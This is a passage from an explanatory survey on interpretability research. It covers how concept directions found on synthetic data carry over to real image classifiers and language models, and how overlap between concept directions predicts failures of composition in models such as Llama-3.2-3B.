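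These results show that the method works on a large model, but the inputs still came from templates and a grammar, which is why the researchers could propose sensible roles. Nobody has a full set of roles for ordinary text. A good fit also doesn't show which roles the model uses, because a scheme that counts from both ends will also fit a network that counts only from the left.

### Directions for reading and writing

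In the mixed code, the direction for reading shape differs from the direction for changing it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) presents a method that finds both without labels. The method groups codes that point in similar directions to find the decoding direction, which is used to read the concept. It then uses the decoding direction to estimate the encoding direction, along which the code moves when the concept changes.

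The first experiment used eight-dimensional codes with three planted concepts and two sources of distracting variation. The method recovered all three concepts, with each detector picking out exactly one, and the estimated encoding directions lined up with the true ones. This result depended on a penalty that keeps each decoding direction perpendicular to the encoding directions of other concepts. Without it, the typical error in reading a concept's strength rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

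They then applied the method to five image classifiers, using two substitutes for the planted directions. To check the decoding directions, they compared each detector with Broden, a set of 63,000 images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts. For one network, they used a larger version of Broden. In one classifier, ResNet18, 407 of 512 learned directions matched a labelled concept, covering 269 concepts in total. The 512 single units had 414 matches but covered only 204 concepts. To count as a match, the image areas that a detector selects and those that people marked need to overlap by only 4% of their combined area. A detector that fails even this test may be meaningless, or it may respond to a concept that nobody marked.

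To check the encoding directions, the researchers took images containing a concept and altered the pixels to make its detector respond more strongly. If the detector and its encoding direction are right, the code should move along that direction. In the two networks for which they show results, about 90% of the directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the observed movement, or were within about 46 degrees of it. This threshold would not distinguish shape from colour in the two-unit mixed code, where their directions are 37 degrees apart. In a layer with hundreds of units, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular, the result is good evidence, though much weaker than the exact match on synthetic data.

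The penalty that was essential on synthetic data made little difference on real data. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a large layer has enough dimensions for the directions to stay nearly perpendicular without the penalty. A synthetic test can therefore exaggerate the importance of part of a method, especially if the codes have few dimensions.

### What stops a conclusion from carrying over

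Even with a valid method, a finding about synthetic data may not apply to real data, for at least four reasons.

Concepts in real data are correlated. Texture-dSprites contains every texture at every size, but a species of plankton has its own typical size and texture. A unit that responded to both size and texture could still match an organism's area closely, so the correlation of −0.91 doesn't prove that the scale unit ignores texture. To test this, the researchers would need images of large and small organisms with the same texture, and their plankton dataset may not contain enough of them.

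The videos of household objects vary in background and lighting, but the dataset labels only category, camera height and pose. If a mug happened to be in brighter light than a bowl, a unit for brightness would look like a unit for category. A unit that mixed category with lighting could also get a perfect modularity score, because the score counts only the labeled factors.

People may not agree on what the concepts in real data are. Texture-dSprites treats texture as a single factor, which makes sense for a flat shape. But a cervical cell has a nucleus and a cytoplasm, each with its own texture and shape, so whether a network "separates texture" in these images depends on whether texture counts as one concept or two. Handcrafted features that describe the two regions separately identified the type of cell 79% of the time, compared with 73% for the learned code. Language has the same problem.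 McCoy and colleagues found that the code for a full stop fits roles based on word order better than roles based on grammar, but that GPT-OSS's codes fit task-specific roles better.

Real concepts also have more possible values. A network can represent three shapes as three values of one unit, and a classifier given only the best unit for shape in coloured dSprites was right 77% of the time. The turntable photographs show 100 objects with no natural order, and a classifier using a single unit identified the right object in only 13% of cases. Shape may therefore fit in one unit only because the dataset's designers chose so few shapes.

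### Predicting failures from angles

One way around these obstacles is to test whether a real model makes more mistakes when it has to combine concepts whose directions are close together, as it should if overlap between concepts matters. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Adversarial Concept Search*. They needed only the concepts involved in a given question, not a complete list.

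They measure the overlap as compositional interference,

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where a₁ to aₙ are the directions for the concepts in a question. The sum includes each direction's cosine of 1 with itself. For shape and colour in the clean code, CI is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. In the mixed code, the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, so CI is 0.9.

Lu and colleagues started with SCAN, a synthetic set of commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". They trained small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands, always with 100,000 training examples. Networks trained on more of the commands kept the words' directions closer to perpendicular. Within each network, the commands with the highest interference were the ones it most often got wrong, except in networks that got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. This pattern also held among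 commands of the same length.

They then tested Llama-3.2-3B on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions where the model could answer each step separately, so that any failure would come from combining the steps. They took one direction from the code for "author of 1984" and another from the code for "birthyear of George Orwell", then computed the interference without running the full question.

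At first, the angles mainly reflected the type of prompt or the general topic. They became informative only after the researchers grouped the codes by such differences and subtracted each group's average. After this correction, the model was less accurate on questions with higher interference (correlation −0.855). The correlation is across groups of questions with similar interference, so it overstates how well the method predicts any single answer. Ranking individual questions by interference still identified the model's failures better than the baseline did.

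Lu and colleagues also predicted when the model would fail to recall a fact in another language. They compared the direction for the fact in English with a subspace for the target language, estimated from 8,000 text samples. The predictions beat the baseline in every language they tested. This could save a lot of work, because a thousand facts in 20 languages make 20,000 combinations, and developers could start by translating and testing the ones most likely to fail.

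The method needs some results from combined questions, because the researchers used 10% of them to choose which layer to measure. The predictions also do not prove that overlap causes the failures. Two steps about similar subjects might have similar codes and be easier to confuse for some other reason, and the researchers did not change the angles inside the model to see whether its answers improved. Their formula treats all overlap as harmful, although they acknowledge that overlap between concepts that usually occur together can help a model recover both.
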